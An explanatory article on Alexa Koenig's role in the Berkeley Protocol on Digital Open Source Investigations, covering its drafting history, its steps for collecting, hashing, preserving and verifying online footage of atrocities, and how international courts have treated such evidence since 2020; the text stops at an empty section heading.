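# Alexa Koenig and the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations

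## How the Protocol came to be written, and Koenig's part in it (2009 to 2020)

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* is a practical guide to finding, collecting, preserving and verifying online material so that it can serve as evidence of war crimes and human rights violations. The UN's human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley's law school published an advance version in December 2020 and the final edition in 2022. They wrote it for investigators at international courts, UN commissions of inquiry, national war crimes units and non-governmental organisations, and for the judges and lawyers who assess what they find. Alexa Koenig, a legal scholar who was then the Center's executive director, sat on the three-person committee that coordinated the work.

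People who investigate atrocities for international bodies tend to arrive late. A commission of inquiry has to wait for a UN organ or a government to create it. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, but its prosecutor needs a referral from a member state or the Security Council, or the judges' permission, to open an investigation. The state concerned may refuse entry. Even if it lets investigators in, they may decide that meeting witnesses in person would put the witnesses at risk. Most investigators also lack full police powers there, so they may be unable to search a building or compel anyone to talk. Meanwhile, bystanders post smartphone footage of events as they happen, and an investigator on another continent can watch it the same day.

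Koenig and her colleague Lindsay Freeman, an international criminal lawyer, described two problems with such footage, its volume and the difficulty of knowing whether to trust it, in *Strengthening Atrocity Cases with Digital Open Source Investigations*, an essay for the law blog Articles of War. They noted that there were more hours of video from the Syrian war than hours the war had lasted. Their example of the second problem is a clip, posted to YouTube in 2014, in which a small boy dodges gunfire to rescue a girl. A Norwegian filmmaker had staged it in Malta, on an old set from the film *Gladiator*. It drew little attention until the uploaders added the title "Syrian Hero Boy" three months later, after which news organisations around the world showed it. A BBC reporter whose team had examined the clip was certain that it came from Syria, though not necessarily from Aleppo. Many of the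 journalists who declined to run it did so because they could not establish who had made it.

### Information, intelligence and evidence

The Protocol defines open source information as information that any member of the public can observe, purchase or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. Observing includes viewing sites that require a login, provided that anyone may register. Purchasing includes paying for a commercial database open to every customer, but not for a service sold only to police forces or licensed private investigators. Requesting means applying to a state agency under a freedom of information law, not asking a company or a private person for information as a favour.

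Information is most clearly closed source when an investigator gets it by contacting someone. An investigator who watches a video on a public page is using open source information. If she then messages the uploader and gets the original file, that file is closed source, even if the uploader sent it willingly. Hacked or leaked documents that someone has posted online are technically open source, although using them may be illegal or unethical. Dark web pages, which readers can reach only with special software such as the Tor browser, are also open source, as long as nobody breaks into anything to view them.

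Open source intelligence is a narrower term, although people often use it for the whole field. It refers to public information gathered to help a decision-maker, usually a military or political one. In an atrocity investigation, that might mean checking whether a town is safe for a team to visit or tracking a suspect's movements. The drafters distinguish this from proving that a crime took place, and they reserve the term "open source investigation" for gathering information and evidence.

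They are even stricter about "evidence", which they use only for information that can help establish facts in legal proceedings. A video on Facebook is information, but whether it is also evidence depends on what it can prove and whether a court will accept it.

### Admissibility and weight

International criminal tribunals generally apply a three-part test before they admit an item as evidence. The item must be relevant, meaning it makes some fact more or less probable. It must have probative value, meaning it helps to prove or disprove a fact at issue in the case. The judges then weigh that value against any prejudice to the fairness of the trial. For instance, a gruesome clip with no date or place might prove very little and still bias the judges against the accused.

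An item that passes this test is admissible. Its weight is how far the judges rely on it when they reach their conclusions, and depends partly on whether other evidence supports or contradicts it. International courts generally have a lower bar for admission than some national courts, and often admit a document even if nobody knows who wrote it. Much of the argument over online material is therefore about its weight, which in every jurisdiction is affected by how an investigator collected the file. A prosecutor typically has to establish that the file is authentic and account for its chain of custody, the dated record of who held it and what they did with it.

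If a man in a video describes a massacre, the court has to be satisfied that the recording is genuine and, separately, that what he says is true.

### The Al-Werfalli warrant

Lawyers noticed at once when the International Criminal Court (ICC) used such material in an arrest warrant in August 2017. The *Warrant of Arrest* (2017) for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander in the elite Al-Saiqa Brigade, concerns the killing of 33 people in or around Benghazi in seven incidents between June 2016 and July 2017. Video exists of all seven incidents, and all of it had appeared on social media.

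In the first video the judges describe, posted to Facebook on 3 June 2016, Al-Werfalli shoots a hooded man whose arms are in the air. In three of the later incidents, without firing himself, he raises his left hand and sweeps it downwards, and armed men shoot the prisoners kneeling in front of them. In the last video, he reads from a paper he calls a decree, then orders men to fire on one row of prisoners after another, and twenty people die. That video went online on 23 July 2017, and the prosecutor applied for the warrant nine days later.

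Prosecutors distinguish crime-based evidence, which proves that a crime happened, from linkage evidence, which connects the crime to a person who may not have carried it out themselves. Linkage evidence is particularly important in cases against commanders. The videos of the hand signal provided both kinds.

Besides the videos, the judges listed witness interviews, internal orders, and reports by international organisations, non-governmental organisations and research centres as evidence for the warrant. Their account of the killings themselves comes mostly from the videos, but *Social Media Content Used as Evidence in ICC Arrest Warrant*, a note by the London barristers' chambers 9BR Chambers, was wrong to call the warrant the court's first based "entirely" on evidence from social media.

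9BR Chambers more convincingly pointed out that the judges had not explained how anyone had verified the footage. *And So It Begins… Social Media Evidence In An ICC Arrest Warrant* (2017), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris two days after the warrant, raised a related doubt about whether the brigade or a third party had posted the videos. Neither gap ruled out a warrant, which requires only "reasonable grounds to believe" that the suspect committed the crime. But a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and in 2017 investigators had no common international standard for making online video strong enough to meet that test.

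### From the 2009 meeting to the final edition

The Human Rights Center had been working on the problem for eight years by then. In 2009 it brought lawyers, technologists, journalists and activists to Berkeley to discuss how digital tools could expose and document abuses. In the Protocol's foreword, High Commissioner Michelle Bachelet and Eric Stover, the Center's faculty director, trace the project back to that meeting.

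The ICC became involved in October 2013, when its prosecutor's office, the Center and two partners held a three-day workshop on digital evidence in Salzburg, according to *Digital Fingerprints* (2014), a web page by CITRIS, the University of California technology institute that was one of those partners. The Center's report on the workshop, also titled "Digital Fingerprints", followed in February 2014. Koenig wrote about it in HuffPost that March, reporting that ICC investigators had compared their own equipment to an outdated flip phone, at a time when human rights researchers and perpetrators alike were using smartphones. A cyber investigator had joined the court's staff only the year before. In its report, the Center urged the court's member states to pay for more digital capacity and the court to work more closely with people who were on the spot when crimes occurred.

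Koenig also announced a second Salzburg workshop for September 2014, where participants would try to establish "protocols" for passing information from non-governmental organisations to the court. So people were discussing a written standard at least six years before the Berkeley Protocol appeared. The workshop produced its own report, *First Responders* (2014), by Rayner, Koenig and colleagues, on how local groups, journalists and health professionals could best help courts collect evidence.

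Koenig traces the Center's decision to take on the larger task to its Investigations Lab, which she co-founded and which opened in 2016. Students there verify online material for human rights organisations, newsrooms and lawyers. As the lab became better known, other organisations began sending it questions, including how to collect and store a video so that a court could use it years later. "We couldn't answer most of them," she said in a Berkeley Law announcement quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Social Media Protocol for Evidence of War Crimes*. She added that the Center realised others were struggling with the same questions.

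Three meetings then shaped the text. In 2017, eighteen people met at Bellagio in Italy to discuss the use of open source information in investigating grave crimes. Four worked at the ICC, and others came from Amnesty International, the Syrian Archive and the video advocacy group WITNESS. OSA Archivum's launch notice, *The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations is Launched*, describes three years of research, workshops and consultations, which puts the start of sustained work at around 2017.

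The second meeting, at the University of Essex in 2019, dealt with ethics, where the professions involved follow different rules. Koenig gives the example of false online identities in *Ethical Considerations for Open-Source Investigations into International Crimes* (2024). Many journalists are not allowed to use them, while human rights researchers may adopt them for protection. Also in 2019, thirty people held a round table in The Hague on the legal issues. They included staff from the ICC, the Kosovo prosecutor's office and the UN's investigative bodies for Syria, Iraq and Myanmar, as well as an investigator from Bellingcat, a group known for open source research.

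Alongside these meetings, the drafters held more than 150 consultations with experts and drew on working groups inside OHCHR and the ICC prosecutor's office. The two publishing institutions then had the draft reviewed and validated.

The Berkeley drafters had two older UN texts as models. The Minnesota Protocol (1991, revised in 2016) sets standards for investigating suspicious deaths. The Istanbul Protocol (1999, revised in 2004) shows doctors and lawyers how to document the effects of torture so that their findings can serve as evidence. The drafters mainly borrowed the form, in which technical specialists and lawyers agree on a method and the UN publishes it for use across countries. The Minnesota Protocol also both guides the people who examine a death and helps others judge whether the examination was credible, and the drafters adopted these two uses for online investigations. Christof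 Heyns, who coordinated the 2016 revision of the Minnesota Protocol, and Vincent Iacopino, a main contributor to the Istanbul Protocol, brought their experience to the Berkeley Protocol's advisory committee.

OHCHR and the Center launched the advance version on 1 December 2020 at an online event that the International Nuremberg Principles Academy organised with five partners. The date marked 75 years since the Nuremberg trials, where prosecutors first used film as evidence in an international court. In their essay, Koenig and Freeman promised the text in all six official UN languages by the summer of 2021. The final edition came out in June 2022 and is now available in all six languages through the UN's library record, OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022).

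### What Koenig contributed

Koenig, Freeman and Stover made up the coordinating committee, which led the development of the text. Only Koenig and Freeman are on the participant lists of all three workshops.

The Protocol's footnotes cite her research. For the history of the field, which goes back to the monitoring of foreign radio broadcasts, the drafters cite an article she wrote with Nikita Mehandru. Most of the other citations of her work are in a single paragraph on objectivity. One is to her study with Ulic Egan of sexual violence, which leaves fewer traces online, partly because women in some places have less access to smartphones and partly because survivors may write about it in code. Another is to an essay she wrote with Yvonne McDermott and Daragh Murray on whose stories open source investigations tend to miss.

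The same paragraph cites a chapter from *Digital Witness*, the handbook that Koenig edited with Murray and Sam Dubberley of Amnesty International. Oxford University Press published it in February 2020, ten months before the Protocol. According to Berkeley Law's *In Brief*, the first print run sold out almost immediately. The book covers many of the same topics for a wider readership of students, activists and researchers. Koenig also published an article in 2019 warning that deepfakes, realistic AI-made recordings of things that never happened, could help people discredit genuine footage.

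Biographies describe her role differently. Physicians for Human Rights' *Advisory Council* credits her with having "directed development" of the Protocol. NSI's earlier *Alexa Koenig and Lindsay Freeman Biographies* (2022) is more careful, stating that Koenig "played a leading role" and that Freeman "led the drafting team". The two descriptions are compatible if Koenig ran the project as head of the Center while Freeman took charge of the writing, which seems the most likely reading. On that reading, it would be a mistake to call Koenig the author of the Protocol.

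People outside the project cannot tell which passages Koenig wrote. Twelve people sat on the editorial committee, including Richard Goldstone, the former chief prosecutor of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, and another sixteen sat on the advisory committee. OHCHR's policy is not to name staff who contribute to its publications, so the people who did what may be a large share of the work are unnamed. The UN's catalogue lists only the two institutions as authors.

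Koenig has since moved from running the Center to a faculty post. The University of Colorado's *Alexa Koenig*, a profile for an advisory board on which she sits, lists her as a research professor at Berkeley Law and co-faculty director of the Center, where she leads the Investigations Program. Some biographies still give her earlier title of adjunct professor. She also helped set up the technology advisory board of the ICC prosecutor's office and co-chaired it for many years.

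## What the Protocol asks of an investigator

Suppose an anonymous account posts a 50-second phone video of a strike on a market. People run between the stalls, then a flash and a column of smoke appear further down the street. A water tower stands behind the rooftops. The caption names a town and blames the air force for an attack "this morning". An investigator in another country, working for a UN commission of inquiry, comes across the clip the same day.

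OHCHR and the Human Rights Center divide an investigator's work into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. They draw the phases as a cycle because she often has to return to the first after learning something in the last, and they accept that she may have good reasons to change the order. She should keep records throughout, since a lawyer may question her about her method years later. The phases come from the 2020 advance version, and the UN's catalogue entry for the 2022 edition lists the same chapters and annexes.

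Before she searches for anything, the Protocol calls for a threat assessment of who might want to disrupt the investigation, how capable they are and how likely they are to try. Here the obvious candidate is the government whose air force is accused. She should assume that someone is monitoring her, use a virtual private network to hide her computer's internet address, and keep her personal accounts and devices out of the investigation. She may use a false identity to view pages open to anyone who registers, but not to enter a closed group or draw information out of someone. Even the permitted use often breaches the platform's terms of service.

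Her managers also have to plan for the footage's effect on her, because watching a lot of violent material can cause secondary trauma. She should first watch a clip with the sound off and in a small window, and cover the injured people while she studies the buildings behind them. She should avoid working alone or late at night, and colleagues should warn each other before they share graphic material. The Protocol treats this as a security matter as well as an ethical one, since people under strain may become lax about precautions.

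### Online inquiry and preliminary assessment

The investigator starts by writing down her question, what she knows, what she is assuming and what she does not know. The claim that the air force carried out the attack comes from a caption, so it is still only an assumption. She should work with several hypotheses at once, looking for signs of shelling from the ground or an accidental explosion as well as an air strike. Her keywords should cover every relevant language and script. She should use more than one search engine and browser, because results vary with a user's location, device and search history. She logs how she found each relevant item, but she need not record every search result.

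She may also monitor sources over time. For example, she could add the anonymous account to a list of pages she checks daily, noting why it is there and who is responsible for checking it.

The material an investigator finds online will be skewed. A strike on a busy market is fairly easy to film, but Koenig and Egan's study noted that sexual violence leaves fewer traces online. An investigator who counted only what was online could therefore get the overall pattern of abuses wrong, even if every video was genuine. To address this, the Protocol advises investigators to find out early who in the area uses which platforms, and to consult people who know the coded language that survivors and perpetrators use.

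Before she saves the clip, she assesses whether it is relevant, looks reliable, is likely to disappear and is safe to download, and what legal duties she would take on by holding it. The risk of disappearance is probably the most pressing for the market video, because platforms often take down graphic footage under their own rules, including some of the most valuable evidence. She should capture the best version she has straight away and look for an earlier one afterwards.

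### Collection

A screenshot may be enough for an internal note, but a possible court exhibit needs more. The drafters list eight things to capture:

1. The web address of the page.
2. The page's HTML source code, the text from which a browser builds the page, which contains more than a visitor sees.
3. A capture of the full page, with the date and time.
4. Any media files embedded in the page, in this case the video.
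5. Metadata, meaning data about the file, such as the uploader's user ID, the upload time and any location tag.
6. Context, such as the comments and the uploader's profile.
7. Details of the collection itself, including the collector's name, the time, the computer's internet address and any false identity she used.
8. A hash value.

The Protocol sets the first three as the minimum for providing evidence in court and all eight as best practice. Taken literally, the minimum is too low for the market clip, because an investigator could meet it by saving the address, the source code and a picture of the page without saving the video. It suits a written post better. Elsewhere, the Protocol asks investigators to collect material in its original format, or as close to it as possible, so anyone who followed the whole text would download the video too.

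A hash value is a fixed-length string of letters and numbers that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. The investigator calculates and records the hash when she downloads the video. If a defence lawyer suggests five years later that someone has edited the file, an expert can recalculate the hash and compare it with the recorded one.

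The Protocol does not say which hashing method to use, because standards change. MD5, an older method, is now a poor choice for evidence because cryptographers can build two different files with the same MD5 hash. As a further safeguard, the collection form at the back of the Protocol has the investigator hash every file she has captured, list the hashes, and then hash the list. The final hash covers the whole package, since a changed file would no longer match the list, and a changed list would no longer match the final hash. She must keep that hash somewhere safe, because anyone able to alter both the files and the recorded hash could calculate a new one.

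A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since collection. If someone staged the market strike, the video's hash would still match, as would the hash of the "Syrian Hero Boy" clip, which was filmed in Malta. Different hashes do not prove tampering when two copies come from different websites, because platforms usually re-encode uploaded videos, and each re-encoded copy is a new file.

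### Preservation

The investigator keeps two kinds of copy. The evidentiary copy is the file exactly as she collected it, and nobody should alter it. She makes working copies for everything else, such as enlarging a frame or adding subtitles, and stores them separately if she can. She also records each copy she makes.

That record forms part of the chain of custody. For the market video, it might show that she downloaded the file on Tuesday at 14:10, that an archivist moved it to offline storage on Wednesday, and that an analyst received a working copy on Friday. The other side could use a gap in the record to argue that someone interfered with the file, even though a gap does not prove it.

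Storage also takes continuing work, because disks fail and formats go out of use. The Protocol repeats a common rule among IT specialists, which is to keep at least three copies, on at least two types of storage, with at least one in a different place. Staff should recalculate the hashes of a random sample of files from time to time, to catch any that have decayed. Someone who wasn't involved in the original work should still be able to find the video, open it and understand what it is.

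Archivists and lawyers both want the file to be "authentic", but they mean different things. To an archivist, a file is authentic if it has not changed since it entered the archive, or if the archive has documented every change. A court wants to know whether the file is what the party presenting it claims, in this case a recording of a strike on that market on that day. A staged video in a well-run archive is authentic only in the archivist's sense. A real recording that someone trimmed without noting it fails the archivist's test, though a court might still accept that it shows the attack. An investigator who calls a video authentic in a report or in testimony should therefore explain which sense she means.

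### Verification

The Berkeley Protocol asks the investigator to determine whether a video shows what its caption claims by examining the source, the file and the content, and then checking whether the results are consistent. Storing the video properly cannot establish this.

The investigator tries to trace the video from the anonymous account back to whoever filmed it. The Berkeley Protocol recommends that she call the earliest version she can find the "first copy found online", not the "first copy online". An earlier post may have disappeared, or the video may have circulated in a private messaging group before anyone made it public. A search could not reveal either, so "first copy found online" is the only phrase she could defend under cross-examination.

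She also reads the account's other posts. If it has shared everyday pictures of the same town for three years, that counts in its favour. If it posted from another continent last week, or belongs to supporters of one side in the war, she has reason to be more careful. A precise claim ("two explosions by the bus station just after nine") is easier to prove or disprove than a vague one, and investigators tend to trust a text written at the time more than one written months later. She may never learn who runs the account, but the drafters do not think this rules out using the video, because she has other ways to authenticate it.

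The investigator checks the video file for signs that someone has altered it, with the help of a forensic specialist if necessary. A phone may record the time and place of filming in the file's metadata, but social media platforms often remove or replace this information when they process an upload. Missing metadata is therefore normal for a video from social media and is not evidence of either forgery or authenticity, so she has to rely more on other checks. She should also be careful with any metadata that remains, since a creation date may be the date on which the platform made its own copy.

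To check a video's content, the investigator looks for details that she can compare with something outside the video. For geolocation, which means working out where the video was filmed, she might start with the water tower, then compare the tower, the bend in the street and the spacing of the rooftops with satellite images and other photographs of the town. One similar tower proves little, but several features in the right relative positions can narrow the location to a particular street corner. The Malta clip would have been much less likely to pass this test.

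Chronolocation, working out when an image was captured, often relies on shadows. If a lamp post is 4 metres tall and its shadow on level ground is also 4 metres long, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. The tangent of the sun's angle equals the height of the post divided by the length of the shadow. The sun usually reaches a given height twice a day, once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the direction of the shadow shows which it was. She needs the location first, because the sun's path depends on it. She also needs other evidence of the date, because the sun stands at 45 degrees at different times on different days. Weather records might help if the street is wet, as might satellite images that show the market intact on Monday and damaged on Wednesday. Shadows can therefore support or undermine the claim that the attack happened in the morning, but they are unlikely to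 establish the date on their own.

She then checks whether the video is internally consistent. Sound travels about 340 metres per second, so the bang from an explosion half a kilometre away should reach the phone roughly a second and a half after the flash. If the flash and the bang coincide, someone may have added the sound later. She also looks for gaps. A clip that begins after the first explosion may still be useful evidence, but judges may give it less weight on questions about what happened earlier.

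The last check is whether anything outside the video supports it. A second video from another angle would help, as would a witness or a hospital's admission records. Ten news sites showing the same clip would not, because they share one source. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on evidence at the ICC, gives the most weight to this kind of support. A video persuades because its source, collection history, location and timing fit with satellite images and testimony, and even a convincing-looking video is weak evidence without that support.

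The Protocol is particularly cautious about identifying people. An analyst without forensic training can match a water tower across images, but should not identify a soldier by his face or the way he walks.

### Investigative analysis

By this stage the investigator may be fairly confident that an explosion hit that market on that morning, but she still has to work out what it means for the case. A weapons specialist might study the crater and fragments to identify the type of munition. An analyst might map the attack alongside other incidents and find that three markets in the area were hit in the same month. An analyst might also chart which units were operating nearby and who commanded them, which can produce linkage evidence, like Al-Werfalli's hand signal in the Libyan videos.

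Each of these steps is likely to reveal a gap, such as a lack of footage from before the first explosion, and the investigator goes back to searching. When she reports her findings, she should describe her method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, state what remains uncertain, and include anything that points away from the suspected perpetrator. If the case reaches court, the head of the investigation will often testify and has to be able to explain what the whole team did.

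### Principles that conflict

The Berkeley Protocol sets out fourteen principles, most of them uncontroversial, such as competence, accuracy and independence. Two of them, data minimisation and preservation, conflict sharply. Data minimisation, which the drafters adapted from EU data protection law, means collecting only material that is necessary for a purpose the investigator can state, and only in an amount proportionate to that purpose. Preservation means saving relevant material before someone deletes it.

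Suppose the anonymous account has 3,000 older posts. The investigator needs some of them to judge whether its owner lives in the town, and the owner could delete them all tonight. But they probably include pictures of children and the names of neighbours, none of whom agreed to become part of a war crimes file. Even public posts can raise privacy concerns, especially when combining them identifies a person whom no single post identifies. Breach of privacy is also one of the few grounds on which ICC judges may exclude evidence.

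A large collection also creates problems for a later trial. Prosecutors may have to review all of it and disclose relevant material to the defence, particularly anything that helps the accused. This can be an enormous task, and the disclosure may expose people the investigator meant to protect.

The Protocol gives no formula for this. It prefers selecting items one by one to downloading in bulk, but accepts that bulk collection is sometimes appropriate and that investigators may collect too much early on, when they cannot yet tell what is relevant. Its main safeguard is that the investigator should be able to give a reason for each item she collects. This seems about right for the market video. She can justify saving the posts that help to establish where the owner was, and probably those from the days around the attack, but not the whole account just because it might be useful one day. The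 argument for collecting more is that she can delete a surplus post later, under a written policy and with a record of the deletion, but may never recover one she failed to save. The risk is that surplus posts could leak before she deletes them.

Openness and security also conflict. Investigators should document their methods so that others can check them, but they also have to hide their identities online and protect their sources. The Protocol suggests keeping operational details separate from the findings that a court may order the team to disclose. It also calls for a record of every false identity, so that the investigator can explain it in court if necessary.

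Accountability also applies to software. An investigator may use automated tools, but she has to understand them, and either she or the developer must be able to explain them in court. Suppose a program sorts 10,000 videos and picks out 40 that appear to show the market. The defence could reasonably ask why it rejected the rest, since one of them might show a military vehicle parked among the stalls. Saying that the software rejected them would not be an adequate answer. She should at least have recorded the program's name and version and what she entered into it.

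The rule does not prohibit commercial products whose code is secret, since the developer may give the explanation. But using them is risky if the company is unwilling to send anyone to testify, and free tools carry a similar risk if their creators are no longer involved. The Protocol also does not specify whether a court should expect a general description of how a program sorts videos or an explanation of why it rejected a particular one, which is much harder to give.

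### Why the drafters recommend no tools

The Protocol mentions a few products, such as the Tor browser, but does not recommend which programs to use. Its drafters chose not to base their guidance on particular tools or platforms because they expected the technology to change and were writing for organisations with very different powers and budgets. An annex instead lists questions to ask about any tool, including who owns it, who pays for it, where it stores data and whether anyone independent has audited it.

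The choice has helped the Protocol to age well, and its advice to record a page's address and source code still holds. The Nuremberg Academy's *E-Procedure* (2025) includes a list of 121 entries for guides and manuals on digital evidence, about half of them from Bellingcat, and many deal with a single product. One is a 2015 guide to collecting photographs from Panoramio, a photo-sharing site that Google closed the following year. Another, from 2019, covers TweetDeck, a dashboard for following Twitter that the company put behind a paywall in 2023. Such guides were probably more useful than the Protocol to someone who needed to do the task at the time, but parts of them stopped working when the product changed.

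The Protocol's lack of specifics is a problem for readers who need to know exactly what to do. A newcomer learns that she must hash the file, but has to look elsewhere for a suitable method and a program that runs it. Starling Lab (2022), a research group based at Stanford, has supplied some of the missing detail. After two workshops in autumn 2022 on archiving web pages about Russia's war against Ukraine, it drew on the Protocol's requirements to write best practices on what a web archive needs for a court to use it. The lack of specifics also makes compliance harder to judge. Much of the guidance describes what investigators "should" do, often "ideally" or "where possible", so two teams could both truthfully say they had followed the Protocol and still give a court files of very different quality.

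## How courts and investigators have used it since 2020

The Protocol does not bind courts, because it is neither a treaty nor a set of procedural rules. Judges can admit or reject a video without consulting it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* describes its importance as practical, since it gives investigators and lawyers a common vocabulary for matters such as provenance, hashing and geolocation. Any wider influence should be visible in, for example, court citations or institutions' rules and training. A court might also accept similar methods without mentioning the Protocol, which would help people who use those methods but would not show that the Protocol had influenced anyone.

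### Citation and adoption

Citations of the Protocol by judges are the hardest to find. No ruling by the ICC or the European Court of Human Rights appears to depend on whether an investigator complied with it. McBride, a London barrister and Council of Europe consultant, wrote in *The Applicable International Legal Framework and Standards Concerning Open-Source and Electronic Evidence* that the European court had not yet had to consider the Protocol. McBride expected that following it, and being able to prove this, would help persuade the court that a trial had been fair.

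His reasoning rests on cases about ordinary policing. In a Croatian case, no record showed how officers had packed forensic samples or whether they had changed gloves between items. The trial court did not examine the defendant's objections, and the European Court of Human Rights found the trial unfair. In a case from Azerbaijan, police waited about twenty minutes after an arrest before searching the suspect, which left time to plant drugs on him. He predicts that the collection record the Protocol calls for would answer the same kind of suspicion about a video. This seems sensible, but it is one lawyer's prediction and not a ruling.

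The ICC's procedure partly explains the lack of citations there. Under the "submission approach", judges usually leave questions of admissibility until they deliberate at the end of the trial. Their judgment is then very long and need not discuss every item of evidence. Trevisan (2022) criticised this approach in the case of Al Hassan, a member of the Islamic police in Timbuktu, where both sides had argued in detail over open source items. Irving and Rewald (2025), in *Digital Evidence Before the ICC*, add that the drafters of guides such as the Protocol draw on what judges say about evidence. When judges say less, investigators and anyone revising a guide have less guidance.

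Adoption is easier to show, at least outside the courts. Starling Lab, for example, built its 2022 advice on web archives around the Protocol's requirements. In September 2022 the ICC prosecutor's office and Eurojust, an EU agency that helps national prosecutors cooperate, issued guidelines for civil society organisations that document international crimes. The guidelines cover witness accounts and physical objects as well as digital files, so they are broader than the Protocol. ICC staff had taken part in the Protocol's workshops, so any similarity between the two texts could reflect shared expertise as easily as borrowing.

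### The MH17 cases

The best-known successes of open source investigation in court concern Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. In November 2022 the District Court of The Hague sentenced three men to life imprisonment for causing the crash and for murder, and acquitted a fourth, Pulatov (*Summary of the day in court*, 2022).

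Meduza's *Flight MH17 trial concludes with guilty verdicts* (2022) reports that investigators traced the route of the Buk missile system from satellite images, photographs on social media and witness accounts, but the proof of the suspects' involvement came from intercepted phone calls. NL Times' *Court* (2022) lists some of the other evidence the judges cited, including photographs of a smoke trail, satellite data showing apparent traces of fire in a field, and data from transmission towers. Fragments of a shape used in Buk missiles were also found in the wreckage and in victims' bodies. The judges found it "inconceivable" that anyone had fabricated so much evidence.

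This cannot be credited to the Protocol, because the photographs dated from 2014 and the trial opened in March 2020, nearly nine months before the Protocol's launch. The online material also wasn't challenged as hard as it could have been, since the District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) indicates that Pulatov was the only defendant with lawyers in the courtroom.

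Ukraine and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia over the same crash and the wider conflict. Russia argued that reports by research groups, including Bellingcat and InformNapalm, were unreliable. In a preliminary decision on whether the case could proceed, the European Court of Human Rights (2022) examined the groups' backgrounds and published methods and found them "credible and serious". Dutch-led investigators had analysed the MH17 material themselves and reached conclusions largely consistent with Bellingcat's, and the judges treated this as support for both sets of conclusions.

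Russia also challenged individual items. One report had used a photograph to place a soldier named Tarasov at Pavlovka, in Russia, in the summer of 2014. The photograph existed in two versions, one with identifying numbers and one without. Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, explained why, and the judges found his explanation convincing. Russia did not address it. Russia otherwise pointed only to signs of "potential" fakery, which the judges said fell well short of establishing fabrication. They also noted that Russia alone held the military records that could have confirmed or refuted the claim.

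The judges also rejected Russia's objection to a cache of leaked emails linked to Vladislav Surkov, a Kremlin official. They accepted the emails because forging so many would have been very difficult, most were dull media summaries, and some of Surkov's correspondents confirmed that their own messages were real. Russia's objection rested on an unsupported assertion that Surkov did not use email.

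In its final judgment in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights kept this approach to evidence but applied a stricter standard of proof, beyond reasonable doubt. It also gave significant weight to the factual findings of the UN commission of inquiry on Ukraine. Although the war was heavily filmed, the commission relied mainly on visits, hundreds of interviews, and inspections of graves, detention sites and weapon remnants. The judges do not mention the Protocol in their passages on the research groups or the commission.

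### Recent ICC judgments

For years the ICC had few chances to test online footage at trial. Al-Werfalli died before he could appear, and Al Mahdi pleaded guilty and was convicted in 2016 of destroying cultural sites in Mali. Kelley (2024) found that the court had relied on open source material mainly to corroborate traditional evidence.

The 2024 judgment against Al Hassan goes further into method. His lawyers disputed the authenticity of several videos that nobody had formally authenticated, and the judges relied on them anyway. They gave four reasons:

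- A witness recognised the places where some of the videos were filmed.
- A geolocation expert independently identified the same likely places.
- A second expert used metadata to work out when someone had last modified the files.
- Other videos, which had been authenticated, showed similar scenes.

These checks closely resemble the ones the Protocol recommends, although geolocation was common practice well before 2020. The prosecution also commissioned a virtual model of Timbuktu to display videos, photographs and satellite images in their locations. SITU Research, which built the model, describes it in *Digital evidence platform developed by SITU used at International Criminal Court trial* as the first such platform in an ICC trial.

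In July 2025 the court convicted Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona of crimes in the Central African Republic. The parties had submitted about 943 items of Facebook evidence, including private messages and screenshots of posts. Irving and Rewald report that the judges saw no reason to doubt that the material was what Facebook had supplied, and dismissed unsupported claims of tampering as speculation. They were much less willing to rely on what it appeared to show, since a post does not prove that the account holder wrote it or that the writer was where its IP address suggests. The judges thought such material would have little probative value without testimony from someone who took part in the exchange or knew about its contents.

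The defence had also argued that Facebook material was generally unreliable, because users can post false information. The judges rejected this and decided to assess the items case by case.

Much of this evidence falls outside the Protocol, because private messages obtained from a company through the Irish authorities are closed source. But the point about authorship also applies to public posts. An investigator could save a post with its address, source code and hash value, keep a perfect chain of custody, and still not know who typed it. In a third judgment, against Abd-Al-Rahman in 2025, the judges declined to rely on a Facebook expert because lawyers had not properly introduced the material they put to him in cross-examination.

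### What the judges told researchers

Because the judgments contain so little detail, McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen (2026) interviewed twelve of the court's judges for *New evidence, new challenges* between October 2022 and March 2025. Eleven were sitting judges and one had recently retired; the court normally has eighteen. Eight interviews took place in person and four by video call. Two of the researchers coded the anonymised transcripts separately, then met to agree on the main themes.

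The interviews were about "user-generated evidence", meaning anything an ordinary person records and a court later uses, whether or not it appeared online. Six judges said they did not know the term or that the court does not use it. Five valued such recordings for showing a crime as it happened, and four thought the recordings could reduce the need for live witnesses, who are expensive to bring to The Hague and may need relocation afterwards. Most thought the benefits outweighed the problems, but one called it "dangerous" to rely on a single recording as direct evidence, and another did not expect to see a case built entirely on this material.

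Nine of the twelve judges interviewed had heard of deepfakes. Two of the other three first learned of them from the paperwork for the interview. Four said the court would have to exclude a deepfake, although the ICC has no specific rule against inauthentic material. The judges did not expect lawyers to succeed by simply alleging that a genuine video was fake, and one pointed out that the test is reasonable doubt, not any doubt. They disagreed about who should have to prove whether a recording was real. One wanted the party relying on it to prove that it was, while another would require this only if the other side disputed it or the judges had doubts of their own. Eleven of the twelve saw no need for new rules of evidence.

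The twelve judges interviewed are a large share of a small court, but they described what they expect to do, which may differ from what they do with a contested video in front of them. The interviewers also told one judge that a very convincing deepfake of the kind of footage seen in these trials would be rather difficult to make, which may have affected the answers that followed. The study does not show what the judges think of the Protocol, which it cites only for a definition.

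### Mock hearings

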